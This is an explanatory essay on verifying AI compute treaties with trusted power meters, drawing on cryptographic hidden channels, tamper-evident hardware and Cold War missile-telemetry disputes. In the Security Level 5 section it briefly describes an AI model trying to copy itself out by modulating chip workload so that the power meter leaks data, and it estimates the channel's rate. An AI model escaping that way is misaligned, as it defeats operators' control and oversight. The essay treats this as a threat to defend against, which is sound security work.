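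*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *w*ᵐ = *k*ˣ × *x*ʸ (mod *p*).

A dishonest meter uses its hidden message as *r*. An inspector who knows *u* can recover it by solving the same equation for *r*:

*r* = *y*⁻¹(*m* − *ux*) (mod *p* − 1)

Take *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, which makes *k* = 8. For the message *m* = 9,

- *r* = 7 gives the signature (17, 15)
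- *r* = 3 gives the signature (10, 5)

Both signatures pass the public check, so the operator sees only a valid signature on a correct reading, while the inspector learns whether the hidden number was 7 or 3. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long. Simmons showed that such signatures can hide as many bits as the open message contains, and that detecting the hidden message is as hard as breaking the signature method.

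An inspector who built the meter could have the secret key needed to read the hidden message. The inspector could also use that key to sign invented readings and accuse an honest operator of a violation.

### How much a dishonest meter could send

According to Simmons, the most popular signature methods by 1998 could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. If the meter at the example site signs its readings every five minutes, at 200 hidden bits per signature it could send out 57,600 hidden bits a day. That rate is far too slow to leak a model's weights, but two signatures would be enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A hidden microphone that turned speech into text could send very roughly 5,000 words a day this way.

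The readings have even more room for hidden data. With 16 bits per reading and a scale that runs to 131 megawatts, each step is 2 kilowatts. Kimpson and colleagues assume meter noise of about 0.5%, which here is about 450 kilowatts, so the last seven bits of each reading are mostly noise. A rigged meter could replace them with an encrypted message that looks just as random. At two readings a second, it could send 1.2 million bits a day this way, about 20 times as much as could be hidden in the signatures.

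Rounding each reading to the nearest half megawatt removes most of the room for hiding data in it. The operator can also put its own meter on the same cable and compare the readings. A rigged meter could still send an occasional bit by rounding a borderline reading up or down, so the operator has reason to release as few results as possible.

One option is to make the signatures deterministic by having the meter calculate *r* from the message and its secret key using a fixed rule. This alone gives the operator little protection, because the operator cannot check that the meter follows the rule without knowing the secret key. A rigged meter could set *r* some other way and still produce valid signatures. The operator needs a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of RSA do, so that any hidden content would make the public check fail.

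The operator would also have to check how the key was made, since Simmons's first example of a hidden channel relied on a specially constructed key. Copying the test-ban stations would not solve the problem, because they have used ECDSA, a signature method that normally puts a fresh random number into each signature.

Timing is easier to control. A rigged meter could encode information by sending messages slightly early or late, but the operator can hold each message and forward it on a fixed schedule.

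To protect an honest operator from invented violations, each side can supply its own signing module. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which reports the outcome of nearly two decades of work at Sandia, describes a system that chains two or more authentication channels, so each party has to trust only the part it contributed. No party can forge a reading alone, nobody has to keep data secret from the others, and an outside arbiter can confirm that the data is genuine. But the paper assumes that the instrument measures accurately and covers only what happens to the data afterward.

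### Choosing meters at random

The operator cannot tell what else is in the device by checking its messages. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. The operator's side could then watch the devices being made, scan the finished ones and take a random sample apart.

Random selection lets the operator learn about the installed meter without opening it and breaking the inspector's seals. Suppose the inspector delivers ten sealed meters for one cable. The operator picks one at random, both sides watch the installation, and the operator dismantles the other nine. If one of the ten contains a radio, the operator has a 90% chance of finding it. If all ten do, the operator is certain to find one. In a large order where the operator dismantles half of the meters, each additional rigged meter roughly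 halves the inspector's chance of avoiding detection.

The two countries could also draw their meters from a common pool. A government that hid a radio in a meter would not know whether the meter would end up in a rival's data center or one of its own.

Dismantling helps only if the examiner can recognize a malicious part. Radios and microphones should be fairly easy to find, but a few altered transistors inside a chip are much harder to detect. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one by one and photographing each with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this is slow, though laboratories could speed it up by working on several samples at once.

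A power meter needs so little computing that its designers could avoid much of this work by choosing an old type of chip whose parts are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Such a chip would calculate digital signatures slowly, which is another reason to sign readings in batches every few minutes instead of one at a time.

### Seals, cameras and erasable keys

A tamper-evident housing shows that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-proof one is supposed to keep intruders out. In the Sandia National Laboratories protocol, the housing erases the signing key when it detects tampering, so an intruder who gets in can no longer sign anything.

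Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident housings, with routine inspections of a random sample, and treat tamper-proofing as an ideal. Past attacks on protected hardware support that caution. One security expert told the team that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component dedicated to protecting keys) they had been able to obtain. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified module from Intel. A host state would have the meter for months and could use far better equipment.

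A seal reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it. In about seven hours, the example site would reach the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, so a monthly visit would uncover a broken seal long after the run had finished, too late to stop it. A meter that erases its key when tampered with gives much faster warning, because the next valid message never arrives.

That silence may also be due to an ordinary fault. If each meter fails once in ten years and there is one on each of the site's 3,100 racks, a meter will fail almost every day. With only three meters, all in the electrical yard, one would fail about every three years. Cameras can show whether anyone touched a meter before it went silent, but they need the same protection as the meter and must not record anything the operator needs to hide.

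This favors measuring power in only a few places. Baker and colleagues think verification with small errors may need a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors. With only a few meters on the main cables, both sides could examine each one thoroughly.

### Getting the readings out

The meter does not need a permanent link. Two 16-bit readings a second add up to about 126 megabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. An inspector could collect the card on each visit, after the operator had read it, but would not learn of a violation until the next visit. Even with a live link, a local copy is useful when the connection fails. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, an early review of the test-ban network, recommended a short-term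 archive at each station.

A live link should preferably run one way. An optical fiber with a light source at the meter and only a detector at the far end cannot carry commands back, so an inspector would have to visit the site to recalibrate the meter or replace its key. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices should in many cases have no internet connection, partly because a message that reached many of them at once could help an attacker sabotage a site. The test-ban review instead recommended authenticating any commands sent to its stations.

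### Meters under Security Level 5 rules

The SL5 draft is meant to exclude equipment like this, made by a rival and connected to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues define the threat as an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. An inspecting government could be an adversary of this kind, and the treaty would let it supply the hardware.

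A meter in the electrical yard could sit in one of the draft's Black Zones, which are areas with no network path to protected information. The meter would connect to a power cable, not a computer, so the protected network would still have no connection to outside networks, as the draft's air gap requires.

A rack meter would have to go inside a Red Zone, where only people with the operator's highest clearance may move about unescorted. Foreign inspectors could still enter with an escort, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades.

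The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so that the weights stay safe even if every other defense fails. A power meter would use very little of the permitted data rate. At 32 bits a second, it would need more than 1,000 years to send 70 billion 16-bit weights.

Even an honest meter can weaken the air gap, however. An insider could vary the chips' workload to send a message through the power cable, and the meter would faithfully report it. So could an AI model trying to copy itself out, a threat that the draft mentions but does not yet specifically address. Two readings a second cover frequencies up to 1 Hz. If the load can swing by 15 MW either side of its average and the noise is 0.45 MW, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives a limit of roughly

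*C* = 1 × log₂(1 + (15/0.45)²) ≈ 10 bits a second

This is still far too slow to leak the weights, but it is fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in less than half a minute. An energy store hides the signal from anyone measuring outside the fence, but a meter behind the store exposes it to whoever receives the readings.

Supply-chain rules are the hardest to reconcile with a foreign meter. The draft calls for lists of approved manufacturers, continuous assessment of suppliers, the same requirements for their subcontractors, and screening of the people who develop components. An American operator cannot screen the staff of a Chinese state laboratory, nor could a Chinese operator screen the staff at Sandia. Building and dismantling the meters jointly would satisfy the rules on inspecting components, but approving the supplier would probably require an exception.

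The exception could be modeled on one of the draft's own rules, which requires connections between protected sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a weakness in one does not expose the data. By the same reasoning, the meter could sign its data with two modules from two different countries.

### What engineers have already built

Most of the parts for such a meter already exist. *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor* describes a Sandia prototype for treaties on dismantling weapons. The prototype records up to 16 industrial measurements, authenticates them with public-key cryptography and transmits them in real time. It samples up to twice a second, the slowest rate at which the facility tracker works.

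Authentication can be added to existing equipment. *Data surety demonstrations (1998)* reports that Sandia National Laboratories' authentication hardware worked both in a new system and as an addition to an existing one. A Sandia patent, *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*, describes how to split off a secure copy of a signal without disturbing the original instrument. An inspector could use this method to take readings from the operator's existing meter, but would then have to trust the operator's sensor.

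Signed monitoring data is also in use outside the laboratory. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty (1996)* recommended using public-key methods for treaties with many members and authenticating data at all critical stations. The test-ban network later began signing its stations' data, and its data center excludes data from explosion detection if the signature fails.

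Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete trusted meter at an AI data center while rival teams tried to falsify its readings and smuggle information out through it. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors as an open engineering problem, though they say existing products might be good enough. They suggest pilot programs first, then attacks by world-class experts, and mass production only after that. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe worked on one chip with nobody tampering with the sensor, and they expect real use would need a tamper-resistant readout and probably an inspector permanently on site.

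Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research, but they argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. At a few very large sites, resident inspectors could watch the meters and the cables around them, so a weak housing would matter much less. Resident inspectors would be impractical at the thousands of small clusters that MIRI's draft would cover, so the meters there would have to resist tampering between visits.

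## Limiting what the readings reveal

Even if the meter reports accurately, its signatures are genuine and it has no hidden channel, it still sends information to a rival government. The two sides therefore have to agree on how much of its data should leave the site. The safest arrangement is to analyze the detailed readings on site and release only a short result, but resolving a false alarm requires disclosing more.

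### Four levels of disclosure

In this example, the operator of the same 100 MW site has declared only inference. Two 16-bit readings a second produce 2 × 16 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 million bits a day, while a daily pass or fail is a single bit. Hourly energy totals fall in between. A fourth option is sealed records, where the operator stores the readings, sends the inspector a short fingerprint of each five-minute recording, and opens a recording only when the inspector challenges it.

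| What leaves the site | Bits a day | What the inspector can check | What a hostile intelligence service could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 2.8 million | Anything, including with tests invented later | When runs start, stop and fail, their rhythm, and how customer demand varies |
| Hourly totals | 384 | A loose limit on total computing | When large runs start and stop, and how demand varies |
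| A daily pass or fail | 1 | Whether the site passed the agreed test | Almost nothing while the site keeps passing |
| Sealed records | About 74,000, which are meaningless without the readings | Anything, but only in the recordings it opens | Whatever the opened recordings show |

The number of bits limits how much can get out, not how much damage it does. A single bit can tell a spy that a training run has begun. But at a site that has declared only inference, a pass merely repeats the declaration. It is also nearly always the expected result. If a compliant site fails by accident on one day in 1,000, the daily result carries on average

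−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits

or about four bits a year.

Sealed records preserve the most evidence, but opening them at random is a poor way to find a short training run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, calculates that 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a flaw present in 1% of the records. A training run large enough to be banned under MIRI's draft treaty would take about seven hours at the example site, or 1% of a month's recordings. To have a 95% chance of opening at least one recording from that run, the inspector would need to see 25 hours of readings every month. A test run inside the site checks every recording and releases far less data. Sealed records are more useful as a backup, for days when the site fails the test or for when someone invents a better one.

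### Why averaging is a bad compromise

Hourly totals, which utilities already collect, are a poor compromise between security and verification. Averaging removes the fast changes that the inspector needs and keeps the slow ones, from which a spy can learn a lot.

Suppose a training run at the example site ends at 2:20 p.m., and the load falls from its average of 89.5 MW to 20 MW. The hourly totals are

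- 1 to 2 p.m.: 89.5 MWh
- 2 to 3 p.m.: 89.5 × 1/3 + 20 × 2/3 ≈ 43.2 MWh
- 3 to 4 p.m.: 20 MWh

From these three numbers, a spy can calculate that the load fell (43.2 − 20)/(89.5 − 20) ≈ 1/3 of the way through the middle hour, at about 2:20. An error of 0.5% in any of the totals would shift this time by less than half a minute. Real loads change less cleanly, but the totals would still show roughly when the run ended.

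The inspector learns much less than the spy from the same readings. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, averaging over even one second ruined detection, and an hour is 3,600 times as long. Monthly totals would hide the end of the run from the spy, but they would not restore the rhythm the inspector needs.

To check energy use, the inspector needs to know only whether the total exceeded the most energy the declared work could have used, not the total itself. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, hidden work can only add energy, so only a total that is too high is suspicious.

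### Analyzing the readings on site

Finding the training rhythm in a five-minute recording takes roughly 100,000 arithmetic operations. A cheap microcontroller could perform these in about a second, so the analysis can run in a small box beside the meter.

The operator and the inspector can analyze the readings without trusting each other's equipment. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have failed with anything beyond very simple chips. The MIRI draft instead gives each party its own computer. All the computers receive the same data, and a result leaves the site only if their outputs match. At a power meter, the operator and the inspector could each supply an analyzer and both see every result before it leaves the site.

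A daily result suits the statistical test that Kimpson and colleagues use to combine recordings. After one honest day, the test's running product would typically be around 10⁻²⁴, and a training run that began the next morning might take a long time to raise it to the alarm level of 1,000. The analyzers should therefore restart the test regularly, for example at midnight.

### An information barrier for warheads

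Weapons inspectors call a device of this kind an information barrier, because it takes a sensitive measurement but releases only an agreed result. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes one that the two countries began to develop in 2007. An inspector might want to confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. Gamma rays from the container would show this, but also the exact mix of isotopes, which the host may regard as secret. The device therefore measures the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and displays only whether it is above an agreed threshold.

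The team built a portable, battery-powered unit from standard electronic parts. In 2010 it could do only parts of the analysis, and only on substitute materials. In 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present, and then had to modify it to make its results more accurate. The team then tested the improved method on standard samples with known ratios. It also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier for the other side to check.

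By 2015 the device could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool and expected it to be difficult to use in the field. Anyone can see when the device is wrong about a standard sample, but an inspector testing a sealed warhead has only the pass or fail result and has to decide how far to trust it.

A practice inspection in 2010 at a real nuclear weapons site went worse. British staff played the hosts, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work or whether the hosts could fool the measurement, so they left without a suitable measurement plan.

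The inspectors needed to know a lot about the building before a one-bit answer was useful to them. The same is true of a power meter. If only a pass or fail leaves the site, the inspector has to be sure that no cable bypasses the meter, and the operator has to share its wiring plans freely. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host could share some classified details, such as those about a site's physical protection, and change its security arrangements to compensate. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) similarly concluded from American work with Britain that effective monitoring depends on balancing the need to protect information against the need for enough of it.

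Data centers have one advantage over warheads. Inspectors can test their meters with a known training job, and the same job would show whether the result changes to a fail.

### Proving a total without showing the readings

A cryptographic commitment fixes data without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so the operator cannot change a recording after sending its hash. But hashing a single 16-bit reading would not hide it, because the inspector could hash all 65,536 possible values and see which one matches. The operator therefore appends a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals that number only when opening the record.

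A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, an electricity supplier that charges more in the evening than at night can use one to check that a household's bill is correct without learning when the customer was at home.

For each reading *m*, the meter picks a random number *r* and calculates the commitment

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ (mod *p*)

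where *p* is a large prime, and *g* and *h* are public numbers chosen so that nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. The meter signs *C* and sends it to the supplier, but only the customer receives *m* and *r*. Multiplying two commitments adds the readings inside them, and raising a commitment to a power multiplies its reading by that number, which can be a price.

In a toy example, *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. The customer uses 3 units at night at a price of 1, and 2 units in the evening at a price of 2. The random numbers are 4 and 2.

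- The night commitment is 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- The evening commitment is 2² × 3² = 36, which leaves 13.
- The customer reports a bill of 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and a combined random number of 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8.
- The supplier combines the commitments as 4 × 13² = 676, which leaves 9, and checks that 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 839,808 also leaves 9.

The bill is therefore correct, but the supplier cannot tell whether the customer used 3 units and then 2, or 5 and then 1. Both patterns cost the same, and the second could have produced the same commitments with different random numbers.

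A data center could prove its hourly energy in the same way by adding up 7,200 half-second readings, each with a price of 1. To show only that the total is below a ceiling, the operator would subtract the total from the ceiling, commit to the binary digits of the difference, and prove that each digit is 0 or 1, which shows that the difference is not negative. The operator can also supply the random numbers and check that the meter used them, so that a rigged meter cannot hide a message in them.

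Proving that a recording passed the test for the training rhythm would be harder, because the test involves logarithms and a search for the best path, but cryptographers already prove much larger calculations. Cankaya cites a system that proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight language model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) in 803 seconds on one A100. That pass takes roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the test needs for one recording. Someone would still have to design the proof, but the computing it requires is unlikely to be the obstacle. With such a proof, the inspector would still need a meter it trusts but would no longer need its own analyzer at the site.

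Physicists have worked on a similar problem with warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues described a way to check a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either. The method protects this information with a physical form of hash that needs no electronics or software, so neither side has to trust a chip.

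### Confidential checks on AI workloads

The main recent proposals for confidential checking use network data instead of power data. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed fitting data centers with simple verification hardware and building a separate data center that both sides have verified, where sensitive records could be checked without being exposed. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

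Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the links between a data center and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, who can later demand that the operator submit the original data to a confidential checking facility. The operator receives a copy of the outgoing light signal through a passive splitter, so it can confirm that only correct hashes leave. The device is meant to stop the results of secret computing from getting out unnoticed, though it does not directly prevent the computing itself. Its designers would limit how much power-supply data may leave the site, because nobody can recalculate such readings afterward and an operator could hide messages in them.

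Cankaya's MIRI draft puts the checking facility inside the data center, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Computers belonging to the operator, the inspector and a third party would re-run a random sample of the recorded work and release a verdict only if they agreed. Cankaya has since called the draft outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs now look likely to be practical sooner than it assumed and there may be less intrusive ways to collect the evidence than tapping the network.

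Analog sensors were among the topics when more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Cankaya doubts that measures such as total operations or the share of computing used for training would be enough, because a treaty might also restrict what an AI system may be used for. This objection to relying on power meters alone is fair, but a compute limit is a simpler rule. A day of power readings fits in about 350 kilobytes and contains no customer messages, so a power test could run every day, and the inspector would turn to network records only when a result needed explaining.

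### What calibration gives away

The test needs a threshold that suits the site, and setting it also discloses information. Kimpson and colleagues suggest calibrating on readings known to contain no training, or on artificial traces generated from each recording. Their daily test compares every recording with 5,000 recordings that contain no training, which would take more than 17 days to collect at a real site. If the inspector received those 5,000 recordings as raw readings, calibration alone would reveal about 48 million bits about how the site serves its customers.

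Calibration can also take place behind the information barrier. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2021) describes a prototype device for inspecting warheads, built from about $700 of parts, that stores the gamma-ray pattern of a trusted reference object and compares other objects with it. Its lights show only whether they match. The device reliably distinguished a valid test source from the same source with a weak second one added, which raised the total count by about 7%. Each was measured 50 times for one minute. An analyzer at a data center could record its own reference and set the threshold without releasing the reference or the threshold.

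Inspectors would still have to verify that the reference is what the operator claims. Nuclear experts face the same difficulty when an object first enters an inspection system, and they call it the initialization problem. Training during those 17 days would spoil the reference, as it would for the chip-level detector, so inspectors would need to be present or to re-run a sample of the declared work. They would also have to recalibrate after major equipment changes, and so would learn when the operator had upgraded.

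### Clearing a false alarm

A fail can have an innocent explanation. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations of a finished model and servers that only process prompts as possible causes. With a daily restart, a compliant site has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, or about one every three years. Under a treaty that covered 1,000 sites, there could be about one false alarm a day.

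Cankaya warns of two ways to handle this badly. If an operator can always blame a malfunction, the test deters nobody, and if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement soon collapses. The MIRI draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that ends with a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open. For a power meter, the procedure could release a little more at each step:

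1. Both analyzers repeat the test on the stored readings. If they disagree, the two sides examine the devices and open no records.
2. The operator names a cause, such as a bulk evaluation from 2 to 5 p.m., and the analyzers report only whether the rhythm was confined to those hours.
3. The operator repeats the job while inspectors watch whether the analyzers detect the rhythm again.
4. Inspectors look at the opened recordings in a room on site and take no copies.
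5. Trusted computers on site re-run a random sample of the work recorded during those hours and report whether any of it was training.

Many false alarms should end at the third step. But that step shows only that the named job could have caused the rhythm, and a cheating operator could keep a suitable evaluation ready as an excuse. The two sides should therefore send some randomly chosen alarms to the fifth step, even when the operator's explanation seems sound. Each step also needs a deadline, since a forbidden run could finish within hours.

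An inspector could also use faults and alarms to spy. A rigged analyzer can leak one bit each time it fakes a fault, so Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the inspector's devices exceed it. False alarms would be more valuable to a spy because an alarm can lead to records being opened. For example, an intelligence service that expected the operator to test new hardware on a certain day would want an alarm that day. Requiring both analyzers to agree prevents the inspector's device from raising an alarm alone.

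The second analyzer does not help if the rhythm is real. Regular bursts of inference requests looked like training in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, so an intelligence service could pose as a group of customers and send such bursts. The simulated bursts moved the load up and down by half, so the intelligence service would need to control much of the site's traffic, which would be easier at a small site than at a large commercial one. The operator could counter this by delaying requests by small random amounts, and its records would show which accounts had sent the bursts.

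A budget for alarms would also discourage this. If false alarms are independent and occur on one day in 1,000, about one compliant site in 160 would have three or more in a year. A third unexplained alarm could therefore lead both sides to check the inspector's equipment and the site's recent customers before anyone opened more records. Kimpson and colleagues caution that false alarms at a real site may not be independent, because the same background load can persist for weeks, so the budget should count repeated alarms from the same cause as one.

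## How arms control treaties handled concealment

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over the encryption of missile test data, which resembles a data center's power signature. Missiles on test flights radioed measurements to the ground, and the rival government listened in, partly to check that the missiles stayed within treaty limits. The government testing the missile had military reasons to encrypt the data. At first the two governments banned only encryption that impeded verification, which led to years of accusations. They later agreed to broadcast most of the data unencrypted and to exchange recordings of it.

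### What missile telemetry revealed

Engineers call these measurements telemetry. A single flight could send back more than 1,000 channels of it, according to Kaiser's *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (1979). American satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations collected the signals. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the National Security Agency, lists what analysts hoped to learn, including how much weight a missile could lift, how far it could fly and how accurate it was.

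The SALT II treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in June 1979, allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, for example, its launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of existing missiles. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any aids for getting past missile defenses. A satellite photograph might show a missile's length but not its weight.

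Telemetry can show this through acceleration. In space, an accelerometer on board measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's remaining mass, *a* = *F*/*m*. If the thrust stays constant while the missile releases a warhead, the masses before and after are related by

*m*₂/*m*₁ = *a*₁/*a*₂

If the measured acceleration rises from 2.0 to 2.2 meters per second squared when the missile releases a warhead, the missile has 2.0/2.2 ≈ 91% of its earlier mass, so the warhead made up about 9%. Analysts who also know the thrust can convert this share into kilograms, and they can count the jumps in acceleration to learn how many objects the missile released.

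An honest government could still want to hide such data. Gertz (1985) noted in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* that intercepted telemetry also helps a rival judge how dangerous a missile is and plan defenses against it. The Soviet tests that first alarmed American negotiators involved a large warhead for the SS-18 missile, and one of Kaiser's sources said the Soviets had been having trouble with the warhead. A government would want to hide such problems from a rival even if the warhead broke no limit.

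### Encryption allowed unless it impeded verification

The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I (1972), banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification but did not mention telemetry. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the United States used the joint commission that handled compliance questions to complain about Soviet telemetry encryption, and wanted the next treaty to address it.

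The SALT II text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* leaves each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information", including encryption, but prohibits "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when this impedes verification of the treaty. The text does not list any channels that must stay readable.

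The negotiators had not agreed on what the rule meant. On December 21, 1978, while US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was meeting Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in Geneva, the Soviet Union encrypted data from another SS-18 test. The next day, Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko had accepted an obligation but not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. Gromyko suggested the joint commission could settle any disputes.

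To clarify the rule, Vance then told Gromyko that the encryption used in a July 29 test would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) records that Gromyko "did not contradict" this. The Americans therefore had Gromyko's silence as evidence of a shared interpretation, but no evidence of it in the treaty. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reports that Washington also warned Moscow it would treat similar encryption under the new treaty as a violation.

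### Why the wording led to disputes

To apply the SALT II rule, the two sides had to know which data were needed for verification, and the United States would not say. By 1985 it was asking the Soviet Union to stop all encryption, or at least return to its June 1979 practices. Soviet officials asked in response which channels the Americans needed. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a declassified paper on American positions for the joint commission, confirms that the United States had been unwilling to answer. According to Gertz, an answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American listening equipment.

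Both positions made some sense. The Soviet Union could hardly respect a boundary that nobody would describe, but with a description, it might have hidden exactly what the Americans could not get elsewhere.

The United States cared mainly about encryption on new or modified missiles. When journalists learned of another encrypted SS-18 test in April 1979, officials told Kaiser that the SS-18 was an old system and that they wouldn't care if its data stayed encrypted for ten years. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how anyone could be sure that a test involved an old missile if the data that would show this was encrypted.

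This problem became serious with the SS-25. The United States judged the missile a second new type, which the treaty prohibited, while the Soviet Union maintained that it was not new. Telemetry could have helped settle whether the missile exceeded the 5% margins, but the Soviets encrypted it. According to Gertz, a secret American report found that no alternative source of data was normally available for the SS-25 and two other new missiles.

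The United States never ratified SALT II, which made the problem worse. When American officials asked about the SS-25 data, a Soviet commissioner denied concealing anything but added that neither side was strictly obliged to follow the treaty. In a January 1984 letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), Ronald Reagan said that Soviet encryption violated the treaty. He abandoned it in 1986, citing encryption as one of his reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

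A similar rule for data centers would let operators smooth their loads unless smoothing impeded verification. It would fail in the same way if inspectors relied on secret sensors on the public grid, because they could not object to a battery without revealing what those sensors could detect without it. Inspectors would have much less to hide if both sides agreed on a meter. The treaty could require that the inspector receive at least two readings a second from a point between the energy store and the chips, and anyone could then check whether a particular battery interfered.

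Publishing the requirement also helps a cheater, who learns which signal to disguise. Angelo Codevilla of the Hoover Institution made this objection to American monitoring in Gertz's article, arguing that the United States had built its systems without considering how the Soviets might manipulate them. The objection is weaker for power readings, because Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector against operators who knew how it worked. Keeping parts of the analysis secret might still protect the detector from some unknown trick, but the operator would then be unable to check the analysis.

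### Concealment, interference and normal practice

In SALT II, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. Jamming a satellite would be interference because it acts on the instrument, while covering a missile launcher could be concealment because it hides what the instrument observes. At a data center, feeding a false current through a meter's sensor would be interference, but flattening the load with a battery changes the power draw that the meter measures.

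The treaty defines deliberate concealment as measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". Its ban on such measures does not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A factory roof that had always hidden assembly work from satellites could therefore stay.

Both parts of this definition are hard to apply to a battery. Operators have ordinary reasons to install one, so an inspector would struggle to prove that it was meant to hinder verification. An exemption for current practices would be equally hard to apply because those practices are changing quickly. A treaty signed today might exempt the capacitors in NVIDIA's current racks but leave the parties arguing over whether the larger ones in the next model are exempt too.

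One SALT II rule prohibits shelters over missile silos if they impede verification by national technical means. It does not contain the word "deliberate", so it applies regardless of motive. American crews had covered Minuteman silos during work in the 1970s to keep out the weather, and the Soviet Union had objected. The negotiators based the rule on a shelter's effect because a shelter can block a satellite's view whatever its purpose.

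A power treaty could use the same approach without banning the battery. Operators could smooth their power draw for any reason, as long as a trusted meter behind the battery still registered a known training job. Inspectors would then not need to work out why the battery was there. Allowing shelters over silos for any reason would not work, because a satellite cannot see under them, but an inspector with site access can measure power on either side of a battery.

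SALT II also let the joint commission discuss unintended obstacles to verification. A similar body could deal with a new battery or rack that unintentionally weakened the inspector's signal, without either side having to allege a violation. Discussion in the commission alone did not produce agreement on telemetry, which suggests that the new body would need a technical test to apply.

Another approach is to make permitted objects look different from restricted ones. SALT II did this for bombers through "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft such features so that satellites could distinguish them from bombers of the same design. Even so, the two sides argued in 1985 over whether other aircraft of this type were tankers, according to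 the CIA document.

An operator could similarly build an inference-only site without the fast connections that let thousands of chips train together. Inspectors would have to confirm this from inside the building, since satellites cannot see network cables. They would also have to allow fast connections within small groups of chips, because serving a large model can require them. The design would make a large training run harder but would not rule it out, especially if the operator used training methods that need little communication between chips.

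Wasil and colleagues suggest that countries could make satellite monitoring of AI more effective by adopting a pledge of non-interference modeled on the later START treaties. Such a pledge would help most at undeclared sites, where nobody can install a meter. But it could not reasonably ban power smoothing at those sites without also covering ordinary factories that use batteries, and a government hiding a data center would already be breaking the treaty.

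### START I required both sides to share the data

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which reversed the earlier rule by prohibiting the encryption of missile test data except in listed cases. They no longer had to decide whether a particular act of encryption impeded verification. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each country had to take measurements during every test flight, broadcast them unencrypted and exchange recordings.

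The new treaty needed this data partly because it limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* shows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains the duties in detail. The table pairs several of these duties with possible rules for power readings.

| START I duty | A similar rule for a data center |
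|---|---|
| Broadcast the measurements unencrypted | Leave the power rhythm readable at a meter behind any energy store |
| Hand over recordings within 50 days of the flight | Keep every reading on site and test it daily |
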